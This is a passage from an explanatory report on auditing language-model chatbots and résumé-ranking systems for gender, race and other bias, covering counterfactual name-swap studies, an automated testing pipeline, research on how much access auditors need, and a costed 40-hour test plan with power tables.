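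Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs overall, but the rate varied by task and was above 2% when the older GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. Human raters largely agreed with the language model about gender, but less about race. To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed personal information and published examples only from public collections of chats, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

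These are the names of chatbot users, not job applicants, so the study doesn't measure bias in résumé screening. But OpenAI could adapt the method by finding real chats in which managers paste résumés, changing the applicant's name and generating new answers. That would supply real prompts, real résumés and a large sample. The test would still cover only the first message of each chat, because a different answer might have led the manager to write something else next.

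Hiring companies can build tests into their own systems. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline developed mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write neutral résumés and then add signals of gender, age, residence, language or disability. Other software ranks the candidates, calculates nine measures of fairness and accuracy, and marks each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

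A company could repeat such a test whenever it updates its model, which is hard to do with handmade résumés. The pipeline also includes unsuitable candidates to check that the ranking works. But a language model that adds a signal may accidentally change how qualified the candidate seems, and any such error would recur in every test. In the demonstration, which used 100 candidates and five jobs, one borderline warning concerned the neutral résumés, so a warning does not necessarily mean bias. The demonstration also tested a ranking method typical of such systems, which provides weaker evidence than testing a product in use.

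An outside auditor negotiating with a vendor may do better to ask for more runs than for access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then used other networks to estimate the gap between groups in each one. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access to the classifier's internal layers. The classifiers had only five inputs, so this is weak evidence about language models, but it is consistent with matched-pair testing, where precision depends mainly on the number of pairs.

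### A plan for 40 hours and $300

Suppose an employer hires for five kinds of job, and its managers paste résumés into a chat website. One tester with 40 hours to test the website can do 1,200 runs at two minutes each.

| Step | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| API: 2,000 pairs for each of the five jobs | 20,000 | 1.2 hours |
| API: 10,000 new pairs for the job with the largest gap | 20,000 | 1.2 hours |
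| Website: 400 other new pairs for that job | 800 | 26.7 hours |
| API: the same 400 pairs, ten times each | 8,000 | 0.5 hours |
| Website: 25 new pairs for each of the other four jobs | 200 | 6.7 hours |
| Website: 50 same-résumé controls | 100 | 3.3 hours |
| Website: 30 positive controls | 60 | 2 hours |
| Website: spare runs for failures | 40 | 1.3 hours |

The 48,000 API runs would cost about $275 at Lo's average price per call. If the discordance rate is 5.8%, the first step can detect a gap of 1.5 points in each job. The 100 website pairs for the other four jobs would reveal only a very large gap.

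The precision of the main website result depends on the correlation between the two routes:

| Correlation | The 400 pairs are worth | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 pairs | 3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 438 pairs | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 527 pairs | 2.9 points |
| 0.8 | 1,040 pairs | 2.1 points |

The tester should expect to detect a gap of about 3.4 points and not count on detecting a smaller one. If tests through the API find a gap of 5 points in one job, this plan can probably establish whether the website has a similar gap. It can't show that the website's gap is below one point, because that would take at least 1,570 pairs even with a correlation of 0.8 and a measured gap of exactly zero.

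Permission to automate entries on the website would help more than a high correlation. Software entering 25 pairs an hour, running continuously for a week, could enter 4,200 pairs, enough to detect a gap of 1.0 points without using the API.
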